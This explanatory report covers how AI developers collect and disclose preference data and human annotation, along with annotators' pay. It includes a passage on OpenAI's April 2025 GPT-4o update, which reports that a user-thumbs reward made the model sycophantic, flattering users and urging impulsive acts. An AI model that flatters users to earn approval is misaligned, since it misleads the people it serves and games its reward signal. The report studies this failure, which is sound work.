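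AI judges tended to reward longer and more heavily formatted answers. Microsoft AI corrected this with the reward model and with a penalty for answers that were unusually long or short for the type of request. At Nvidia, the preference for longer answers had come partly from English human labels.

Microsoft AI didn't simply add the rewards together, because the one with the largest numbers would have dominated. For instruction following, the checks on the instructions come first. The reward model, and with it human preference, counts only if all the answers in a group do equally well on those checks. If one of four answers breaks the word limit, for example, only the checks affect training.

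Microsoft AI gave the lowest possible reward to any answer that broke the safety policy, however good it was otherwise. AI judges applied the written policy to identify these answers, because a reward model for general quality can evidently miss violations of specific rules. Microsoft AI had found that its reward model gave a score of at least 3 to 87.8% of the answers that broke the policy.

The helpfulness specialist supplied 33% of the examples used to combine the three models but only 2% of the text, because reasoning traces for science and code are much longer. A short final round of reinforcement learning with a similar mixture of rewards then improved safety and style. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* also describes human comparisons as a direct signal of whether better benchmark results mean a better experience for users.

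### The checklist, and the reasons for the differences

The table covers the post-training sections of Apple's two reports, Amazon's overview of training and the main text of the Phi-4 report.

| Item | Apple | Amazon Nova | Microsoft Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of comparisons | "A large volume" | Not stated | About 1.09 million pairs |
| Annotators | Human; number not stated | Human; number not stated | None described for the main pairs |
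| Pay and location | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Instructions | Qualities to grade listed | Not stated | Judge's prompt published |
| Form of judgement | Four strengths of preference, plus separate grades | Not stated | Effect on success; scores for accuracy, style and detail |
| Agreement | Graders differ on 20–30% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Models that wrote the answers | Committee of Apple's own models | Not stated | Phi-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo |
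| Data discarded | Prompts with low cohesion; share not stated | Not stated | Questions that were too easy or too hard; share not stated |
| Human share of labels | All, for the 2024 reward model | Human data for the reward model; share of DPO pairs not stated | At most about 4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 has no single figure for the last row, because the weight of its human signal depends on the prompt.

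Privacy policy affects where the prompts come from much more than it affects who judges the answers. Apple says it does not train on users' personal data or interactions, which rules out learning from users' votes in its products. It could still have used either hired annotators or an AI judge, and it hired annotators. Microsoft AI used filtered conversations from its consumer Copilot assistant, excluding users who had opted out of training, but it describes them as a source of prompts, not of preferences.

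Cost explains more, though the companies mention it mainly for other kinds of data. Apple says that human-written mathematics solutions are exceptionally resource-intensive to collect because they require experts. Microsoft AI says it uses AI judges for speed. Phi-4's developers deny that synthetic data is just a cheap substitute, but they are referring to pre-training. A developer can avoid annotation costs by reusing old data. The recipe for *Rufus-Air* (2026) needed no new human labels. It took prompts from Anthropic's 2022 set, ignored the labels, and used an openly available reward model to score the new answers. The recipe still calls this stage RLHF, so the term alone is not evidence that a developer paid anyone to compare answers.

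Model size doesn't explain the differences either, since Apple's on-device model and Phi-4 are both small but sit at opposite ends of the range. Each model's purpose seems a better explanation. Phi-4 was meant to excel at questions with right answers, which a program can check, whereas Apple needed summaries and rewritten messages that people would like, which a program can't check. Neither company gives this as its reason, and the explanation doesn't account for Microsoft's use of GPT-4o to judge 798,000 Phi-4 pairs on accuracy or overall quality, since people could have compared many of them.

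## System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main ChatGPT and Claude models private, and the main public document on each new model is its system card. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, but it introduces the training data, post-training and paid workers on a single page.

### OpenAI's list of sources

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists three kinds of training data: public information from the internet, information from partner companies, and information "that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". Preference comparisons presumably belong to the third kind, but so would handwritten SFT examples and questions typed into ChatGPT. The software developer Simon Willison quoted the sentence on his weblog and found the card vague about training data, "as usual".

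OpenAI used the same sentence for GPT-5.3 Instant and, in April 2026, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, shortens the list to "diverse datasets", leaving out users and trainers. In the rest of the passage, OpenAI explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, but doesn't explain where the rewards come from. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't specify there whether people, models or programs did the grading.

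OpenAI probably used the same kinds of people to produce data for Astra as for its earlier models, although the shorter sentence in the Astra card could suggest that it had stopped using people. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that developers publish under the European Union's AI Act, lists "human-generated text" among the training data. OpenAI completed the form a day before the card came out. The form adds that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the models, including examples of office work made with experienced professionals. OpenAI may also train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings.

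The form has no question about preference comparisons, and OpenAI doesn't mention them. The form has only broad bands for the quantity of text, and the highest starts at 10 trillion tokens. A million comparisons of the average length Meta reported for Llama 3 would come to about a billion tokens, or 0.01% of that minimum. OpenAI ticked the same band and gave the same description of the text for GPT-5.2.

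OpenAI also lists synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and from specialised models, some made by other companies. The examples cover instruction following, reasoning and safety, among other things. The data could include AI labels, but the form doesn't separate answers a model wrote from judgements it made.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI has been much more open about one failure. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

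OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, the company often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. Training starts with SFT on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, with several reward signals that reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. OpenAI says the choice of signals and their weights shape how the finished model behaves.

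The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The feedback change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the thumbs data probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

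A new signal can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. In an invented example, a user writes that he will quit his job tomorrow to sell candles, and the model produces a frank answer and a flattering one. Suppose that OpenAI adds the rewards from the two signals, each multiplied by a weight.

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total, weights 80:20 | Total, weights 50:50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
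| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one when the thumbs reward has more than 37.5% of the weight, and training then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI has not published the real weights or the formula. Microsoft AI's rule for MAI-Thinking-1 avoids this kind of trade-off by putting checks on instructions ahead of the reward model.

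A thumbs rating also differs from a paid comparison. The user sees one answer, has no instructions, and reacts before finding out whether the advice was good. The data includes only people who press a button. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers that no user has rated, so OpenAI must have predicted the ratings somehow. It probably used a reward model trained on past ratings, though it doesn't describe one.

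OpenAI also does not identify the primary signal. If it was a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, as in InstructGPT, the update moved weight from those annotators to users, but that is a guess.

OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem for several reasons:

- Its standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process.
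- A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings and by users' choices between two answers. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on that measure, whatever is wrong with its advice.
- Some of the staff who tried the model by hand reported that it "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not among the problems they had been asked to look for, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

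OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Because OpenAI withdrew the whole update, the rollback didn't show which change had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has published no test of the model with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. Blank and colleagues found with Olmo 3 that sycophancy can also arise without any user votes.

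It is also a little unclear how OpenAI used thumbs ratings before the April update. Its first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the ratings as one of the ways the company teaches models to apply the Model Spec, and says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second post presents the thumbs reward as new in the April update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

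OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not say how it would measure that or promise to stop using thumbs ratings. It also committed to testing for sycophancy, to treating bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to announcing small updates as well as large ones. Willison (2025) criticised the first post as "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, which reminded him of a good engineering report after an outage. The second post is still a rare account of how the weight given to a preference signal affected a product in use.

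### Claude's crowd workers and constitution

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the company hires workers on data work platforms to improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means trying to make a model behave badly.

Anthropic pledges to use only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and commit to safe workplaces. Its contracts with these platforms include standards for workers' wellbeing. The passage does not define fair pay or give wages, countries or the number of workers. Google's living-wage clause for Gemini 1.0 was a little firmer.

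The same page describes post-training as "aimed at" an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave. Constitutional AI is one way to pursue that goal, but a developer could also have annotators apply the principles, or write SFT examples that follow them. The card lists synthetic data from other models among the training data, but its account of the training process doesn't specify how much of the judging was done by AI models.

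Anthropic's European form for the same model, the *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" under both text and image data. Together with the card, this makes it very likely that human comparisons helped to train Opus 5. That is not proof, because the card refers to Anthropic's models in general and the form does not specify whether the preferences came from people or models.

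Anthropic may also train on chats and coding sessions if users allow it or send feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons. It does not specify whether the rating itself becomes a reward, as it did for GPT-4o. Anthropic may also use data derived from its employees' work with internal versions of its models.

In the table, "not mentioned" refers to each card's passages on training data and workers and to the whole of each European form.

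| Subject | GPT-6 Astra card | GPT-6 Astra EU form | Claude Opus 5 card | Claude Opus 5 EU form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid workers | Not mentioned | Vendors and professionals create data | Crowd workers, with a pledge on pay | Not mentioned |
| Preference data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Workers select preferences | Used in reinforcement learning |
| Users' conversations | Not mentioned | Used, subject to settings | Not mentioned | Used if users allow it or send feedback |
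| AI-generated data | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic each mention paid workers in one document but not in the other, so a single document is not a reliable guide to whether a company used them.

Later Claude cards are unlikely to settle these questions. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, part of a series on what is new in system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) found "no meaningful differences" between the training section and earlier ones. If Anthropic changed its mix of human and AI labels between these releases, an unchanged section would not reveal it.

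### Can published principles stand in for annotators' instructions?

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution are public, but annotators' instructions mostly stay private unless they leak. The public documents may not be a good substitute for those instructions.

OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things it considers when it designs rewards, so the Model Spec indicates some of what training is meant to encourage. If a developer gives the text to an AI judge and asks which answer follows it better, the text is part of the judge's instructions.

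A person comparing answers usually needs more detail than a statement of principles provides. OpenAI's safety policies add this detail to the Model Spec. According to the Astra card, the Model Spec sets out principles for dealing with teenagers, and the safety policies turn them into age-specific provisions, with stricter thresholds than for adults on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. An annotator would need to know the threshold to decide whether an answer to a 15-year-old went too far.

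Annotators' instructions also have to cover cases where both answers are flawed, as in Nvidia's Euro 2024 example. The principle that answers should be accurate counts against both, but Nvidia's annotators could still choose between them because their instructions put the user's actual question first.

Published principles are good evidence of what a developer wants from its model, and outsiders can test the model against them, but they don't show how much weight the principles had in training. According to OpenAI, its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when the company released a GPT-4o model whose rewards had encouraged it.

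### Why the companies keep training details private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic doesn't mention preference data, but the second reason would presumably cover them.

Competition is a plausible motive for withholding these details. Grading rules, the mixture of rewards and the choice of models to compare come from expensive experiments, and a rival could copy them. Nvidia showed that disclosure is possible by publishing its HelpSteer3 instructions and labels in full, but it sells the chips other companies train on and so gains when they train more, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their assistants. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold annotators' pay or the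 countries they work in, although a rival might use pay rates to hire away the same people.

Privacy and contracts explain less of what goes unpublished. A company can't publish its users' conversations, but reporting how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it used wouldn't expose anyone. Anthropic's standards for workers' wellbeing are in its procurement contracts, and the company could easily publish the standards without the prices.

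Anthropic proposes to give outsiders access instead of publishing more. In October 2026 it announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its own conclusions about risk. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that, to judge a model's risks, reviewers may need information that companies regard as intellectual property.

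Under the agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public without revealing the redacted content. METR says it will describe the limits of its access. Critics still object that the companies choose their own reviewers.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, but the list of exclusions does not name preference data. METR could perhaps find out what share of Claude's labels came from people. It would have a reason to look if the labels were relevant to a risk, as the thumbs ratings were for GPT-4o, but it seems less likely to report how many annotators there were or what they were paid.

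## Outside scores of what developers disclose

METR will look closely at one company, whereas the Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses many companies on the same 100 questions. A foundation model is a large model with many uses, such as those behind chat assistants. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published editions of the index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In late July 2026 the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still listed the December 2025 edition as the newest.

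### How a company earns its score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each question, or "indicator", as zero or one point. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports on their own flagship models. The researchers compiled reports on six other companies from public documents, with an AI agent as a second searcher. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by an average of 9.7 points.

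Twelve of the 100 indicators concern how a company obtained its data, and five of those bear on preference data:

- **New human-generated data sources.** The company names its five largest sources of data that people made for the model, such as an in-house team or a vendor.
- **Instructions for data generation.** It discloses what it told each source to do.
- **Data laborer practices.** It gives the workers' pay, any country where at least a quarter of them are located, and any protections they have.
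- **Synthetic data sources.** It names the models that generated training data.
- **Synthetic data purpose.** It explains what the generated data were for. One of the researchers' sample answers describes a model that writes candidate answers for people to choose between.

None of the five requires a company to disclose the number of comparisons, the rating scale, the agreement rate, the share of data discarded or the share of labels that came from humans. A company could therefore earn all five points and still leave out most of what a full account of preference data would contain.

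A company can also earn points without describing any annotators. If it acquired no new human data, it gets the first three points for saying so. If it did acquire some but doesn't know how its vendor treats the workers, it can earn the third point by admitting that. Rewarding candour is reasonable for a transparency index, but a company can earn these points without outsiders learning how it collected preferences.

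### The 2025 results

The last column below is exact for IBM, AI21 Labs, Meta and the three companies that earned no points on the 12 data indicators. For the others, it gives the most they could have earned, given their total for those indicators. OpenAI, for example, earned one point out of 12, so it cannot have more than one of the five.

| Company | Model | Total score (of 100) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Preference-data indicators (of 5) |
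| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | 12 | 5 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | 7 | At most 5 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 11 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | At most 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 | At most 4 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | At most 2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | 1 | At most 1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | 2 | At most 2 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | 4 | 0 |
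| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | 2 | At most 2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Wan and colleagues give two totals for Anthropic (43 and 46) and two for Meta (28 and 31). Only the higher totals fit their average of 40.69.

IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, both have full marks on preference data, but they earned them in very different ways. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM received three points for stating that it "did not acquire net new human-generated data". It received the other two for naming the models that generated its synthetic data (two from Mistral, one from Microsoft and two of its own) and saying that it used the data in SFT and reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, instruction following and harmlessness, among other things.

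IBM may still have trained Granite on human preferences. It says it licenses data from four suppliers, including Scale AI, but doesn't say what it bought. Scale AI supplied annotators to OpenAI and Nvidia, so the licensed data could include people's judgements. The researchers also count ready-made preference datasets as public data rather than new human data, so a company could train entirely on HelpSteer2 and truthfully report none.

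According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, an in-house AI21 team in Israel rates answers for bias, toxicity, misinformation, consistency and accuracy. When an answer rates poorly, the evaluator writes a better one. After each update, the team compares the new model with the old one. AI21 reports salaries of $60,000 to $150,000, depending on the role, so the range may include managers as well as annotators. These conditions are very different from those of crowd work, which may be one reason AI21 was willing to publish them.

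AI21's answers were scored leniently. The company summarised its instructions instead of reproducing them and described no labour protections, but it received both points. It also earned a point for its answer to a more general question, on all the ways it acquires data, though that answer leaves out human annotation.

AI21 says that a checkpoint (an intermediate version) of Jamba 1.6 generated candidate answers and that people chose between them for RLHF. If so, the comparisons were on-policy. But AI21's statement repeats the researchers' sample answer almost word for word, with its own model names filled in. The statement may well be accurate, since a company with the same process could reasonably copy the wording, but I would give more weight to the description of the team, which AI21 wrote in its own words.

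Stanford CRFM records that Meta, which wrote its own report, answered "Not disclosed" to all five questions for Llama 4 and scored zero on each. But Meta had published much more about how it collected comparisons for Llama 3.

### Why IBM scored 95 and xAI 14

IBM earned every available point for what it disclosed about the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. It sells mainly to businesses, as do Writer and AI21, the next two companies in the ranking. Businesses that build products on a model take on some of its legal and safety risks, so they have a reason to ask how the developer made it. In IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, Heiko Ludwig, who manages data platforms for Granite, says the company's pitch to customers has always been "Here is how the sausage is made".

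IBM may also have had less to protect. It estimates that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million in total, which is small by the standards of the largest developers. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

IBM also put work into its answers, almost all of which follow the format of the researchers' samples. The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers disclose and say did not affect the scores. IBM's score seems explainable without the partnership, and Google's is close to the average.

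xAI did not submit a report, so its score rests on what the researchers could find. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Part of that gap comes from taking part, because a company can reveal things in its report that no search would have found. To check for a difference in openness as well, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or model weights. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these and the others 3.5, so the non-participants were less open there too, though by a smaller margin.

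The researchers probably missed little about xAI's data. Across the six companies, the AI agent found extra information on an average of only 0.5 of the 34 indicators about a model's resources, though it found far more on how companies govern a model's use.

Anthropic withheld information for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying it is proprietary. Google cites the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, as a reason not to disclose more about how it acquires data. This risk is a fair reason not to name a small annotation vendor, which an attacker might try to join, but a poor reason not to publish annotators' pay.

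### Do open weights go with open labour data?

Five of the 13 companies had released the weights of their models in the index: AI21, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. Together they earned 52% of the available points for data acquisition, compared with 18% for the eight companies with closed models. AI21 and IBM account for nearly all of the difference, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta together earned 22%.

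The link is even weaker for information about annotators. Among the five open developers, IBM says it acquired no new human data, Meta disclosed nothing, and AI21 describes its annotators. Alibaba and DeepSeek can each have earned at most two of the five points, so neither can have all three points for human data. The comparison covers too few companies to settle much, but it gives no reason to expect that a developer who releases a model's weights will also say who judged its answers.

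The index also leaves out several of the developers that have disclosed the most about preference data. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft declined to take part, and Zhipu did not reply. Ai2 is excluded because the researchers score only companies.

### The fall from 58 to 41

The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to 40.69 in December 2025, but only nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition are unchanged. Another 55 are new and 36 are altered versions of old ones. Many of the indicators are stricter. A developer could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it trained for.

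The set of companies also changed. Nine companies appear in both editions. Eight of them have published totals that allow a direct comparison:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
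| Average | 52.9 | 47.1 | −5.8 |

AI21, the ninth, lost fewer than 10 points. The average for companies in both editions therefore fell by 5 or 6 points, about a third of the headline drop. Most of the remaining drop comes from replacing five developers that had averaged a little over 60 with four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 21.5.

Even the smaller fall reflects both stricter questions and real changes in disclosure, and some of the largest drops have particular causes. Mistral, for example, was scored on an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% did in 2025.

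Comparing a developer's answers to the same question in different years avoids most of these problems. AI21 disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Wan and colleagues identify one clear decline in disclosure about human data. Meta earned a point for disclosing its instructions for creating data in 2024, when the index covered Llama 2, but lost it with Llama 4.

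Labour scores as a whole are harder to compare across editions. The earlier editions had a separate group of indicators on data labour, including one in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) on whether a developer discloses the wages it pays. The 2025 edition covers pay, location and protections in a single indicator. Human labour was also one of the areas where companies disclosed the most new information in 2024, but part of that year's rise in labour scores came from several companies reporting, as IBM did in 2025, that they had used no such labour.

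### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement took effect in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026, and applies whether or not a company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. Wan and colleagues designed their 2025 data indicators to match the categories in the EU's form, and expect the law to raise scores in future editions.

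The form may reveal less about preference data. It mainly covers where the data came from, and has no question about annotators' pay, their instructions or preference comparisons. Anthropic could therefore mention preference data in its form, and OpenAI could leave them out.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. For labelled data, the summary must describe the types of labels. A developer could presumably meet this requirement by writing "preference labels". The law does not require developers to say whether people or models supplied the labels, or what any human labellers were paid.

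## Contracts, leaked instructions and annotators' accounts

Neither the index nor the law requires developers to describe how their annotators worked, but other people sometimes describe it. Lambert has written about buying human data, and journalists have obtained vendors' instructions and interviewed annotators.

### How a contract runs

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the purchase of human data from the buyer's perspective. His former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, commissioned such data, and he says it did so in the same way as the big laboratories.

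The buyer first has to find a vendor, such as Scale AI. Vendors can't organise enough annotators to meet demand, so they favour large budgets and well-known names, though they often discount the first batches to win a customer. Buyer and vendor then agree on long instructions that cover awkward cases and set priorities.

They also agree on dates. A developer has to book work in mathematics or code weeks ahead and can't always postpone it if its next model is late. Annotators may then compare answers from a model that the developer is about to replace.

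In a typical small contract, worth about $500,000, the vendor delivers a batch of comparisons every week for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If not, the annotators keep comparing answers from a model in which the buyer has little confidence. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no finished model used.

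Vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to release the data openly, sometimes in the fine print. This is one reason that even developers who would be happy to publish their data don't. But the terms are evidently negotiable, because Nvidia published the labels it bought from Scale AI. A ban on releasing data also wouldn't obviously stop a developer from reporting how many comparisons it bought or how often annotators agreed, so the terms explain missing datasets better than missing statistics.

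Lambert adds that some vendors have listed as customers companies that had never worked with them. Much of the public information about which developer used which vendor comes from such lists or press reports, so it calls for some caution.

### Instructions left in public files

In July 2025 the data vendor Surge AI took down an 83-page document on AI safety after a reporter asked about it. According to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025), anyone with the link had been able to open it on Google Docs. Surge, which hires annotators through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech, had revenue of $1 billion in 2024.

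The document tells annotators when to mark a chatbot's answer as unsafe. Many of its rules turn on small differences between requests:

| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
| --- | --- |
| How do I break into an office building? | How do people break into office buildings? (in general terms) |
| Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how models compare |
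| An essay on gay people all pushing an agenda | A joke about gay people that isn't insulting |

Medical advice is "always prohibited", and the chatbot should refer the user to a professional instead. Claims that AI will take over the world count as unrelated to safety.

According to the introduction, most of the changes in this version, dated July 2024, let chatbots do more. Annotators are also told that if they mark an answer as unsafe when they think it is fine, they may well be misreading the rules. An annotator following the old version could therefore have marked an answer as unsafe that a colleague following the new one would accept. If a developer trained on labels from both periods, the contradictions would look like careless annotation.

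Surge replied that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were deliberately provocative. The reply is not entirely convincing, because the update was only a year old at the time and the introduction addresses people who are marking answers. Surge could still have used the document for its own research and given its clients' annotators different rules.

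It is also unclear which assistant the rules were for, if any. Inc. names Google and OpenAI among Surge's clients, and Futurism adds Anthropic, but neither connects the document to a particular model. The document is good evidence that a vendor's safety rules can be much more detailed than the principles OpenAI and Anthropic publish, but not of what any one developer's missing instructions contain.

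Scale AI made a similar mistake earlier in 2025, and restricted access to its documents after Business Insider reported that outsiders could open them.

### The people who rated Google's answers

Google's raters have given the fullest accounts of their work. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg story published in July, drew on interviews with six current contract workers and copies of their instructions. Outside companies, including Appen and Accenture, employed the workers. Google later renamed Bard to Gemini.

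One Appen worker described a typical task, comparing two answers about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care for helpfulness and relevance. The six-point guidelines for judging helpfulness covered qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence. Raters could rely on their own knowledge or a quick web search, and the guidelines said, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines called a minor error in a reply to the question of who he was.

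Some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes, while the annotators for *Cheems* averaged 12 minutes for each three-way comparison. Google's instructions included an example about the dose of a blood-pressure drug. A label made in three minutes is poor evidence of whether such a dose is correct, though it may fairly reflect which answer reads better.

Google replied that some of the workers may have been judging tone and presentation, not accuracy. It also said the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". That may be literally true even if Google trained a reward model on them, as it did with raters' judgements for the first Gemini models.

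Alba found some workers earned as little as $14 an hour. Google said its suppliers, as the employers, set pay and hours. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that some such workers earned well below a living wage. This does not necessarily contradict the Gemini report's living-wage clause, which may be newer than the Bard work or cover other people.

Later reports concern GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company that supplied raters for Gemini. Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023 that included writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees (Goreja (2025), summarising an investigation by WIRED). Outlook Business, drawing on the same investigation, reports that full-time super raters at first earned $28–32 an hour. GlobalLogic later hired others through third parties at $18–22 an hour, and general raters reportedly earned even less.

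Even on a team that included experts, an expert did not necessarily judge each prompt. Raters could once skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Google told GlobalLogic that its raters should no longer skip them, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance.

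The only estimate of the size of this workforce comes from someone who was helping GlobalLogic's raters. She told The Nation (2025) that Google might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. She wasn't in a position to count them, and the total would include people who did other work, such as the Accenture staff who wrote answers for Bard and the GlobalLogic super raters who edited and rewrote Gemini's answers.

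More than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products lost their jobs in 2025, the largest number of them at GlobalLogic. Some feared they had trained the systems that would replace them. If so, Google was using human ratings to build AI raters, which would fit its growing use of model-based rewards. But the layoffs alone don't prove this, since a company may also cut staff to save money or when a project ends.

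### From crowd workers to specialists

By 2026 much of the reporting was about people with professional qualifications, who often did something other than compare two answers. According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), developers had worried that chatbots trained on ratings sounded clever but remained unreliable. Models were improving faster at programming, where a computer can check the result. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write down what makes a piece of work good, so that advertising copy or financial analysis could be checked in a similar way.

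The article follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. She took a job with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, after seeing an ad for copywriting at $45 an hour or more. Several hundred people on her project wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. SFT and rubric rewards use these materials. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it.

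The change makes counts of human labels harder to compare. If a vendor charged $50 an hour for either kind of work, a $500,000 contract would buy 10,000 hours, enough for 200,000 three-minute comparisons or about 3,300 of Katya's tasks at three hours each. Specialists cost more than $50 an hour, so the real gap is probably wider. An AI judge can use each list to grade any number of answers, so a developer that reports fewer human judgements hasn't necessarily spent less on them.

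Annotators still did rating work. Katya's project ended within days of her joining, and Mercor then offered her work assessing a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and how well it followed instructions. The introductory video call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after the offer.

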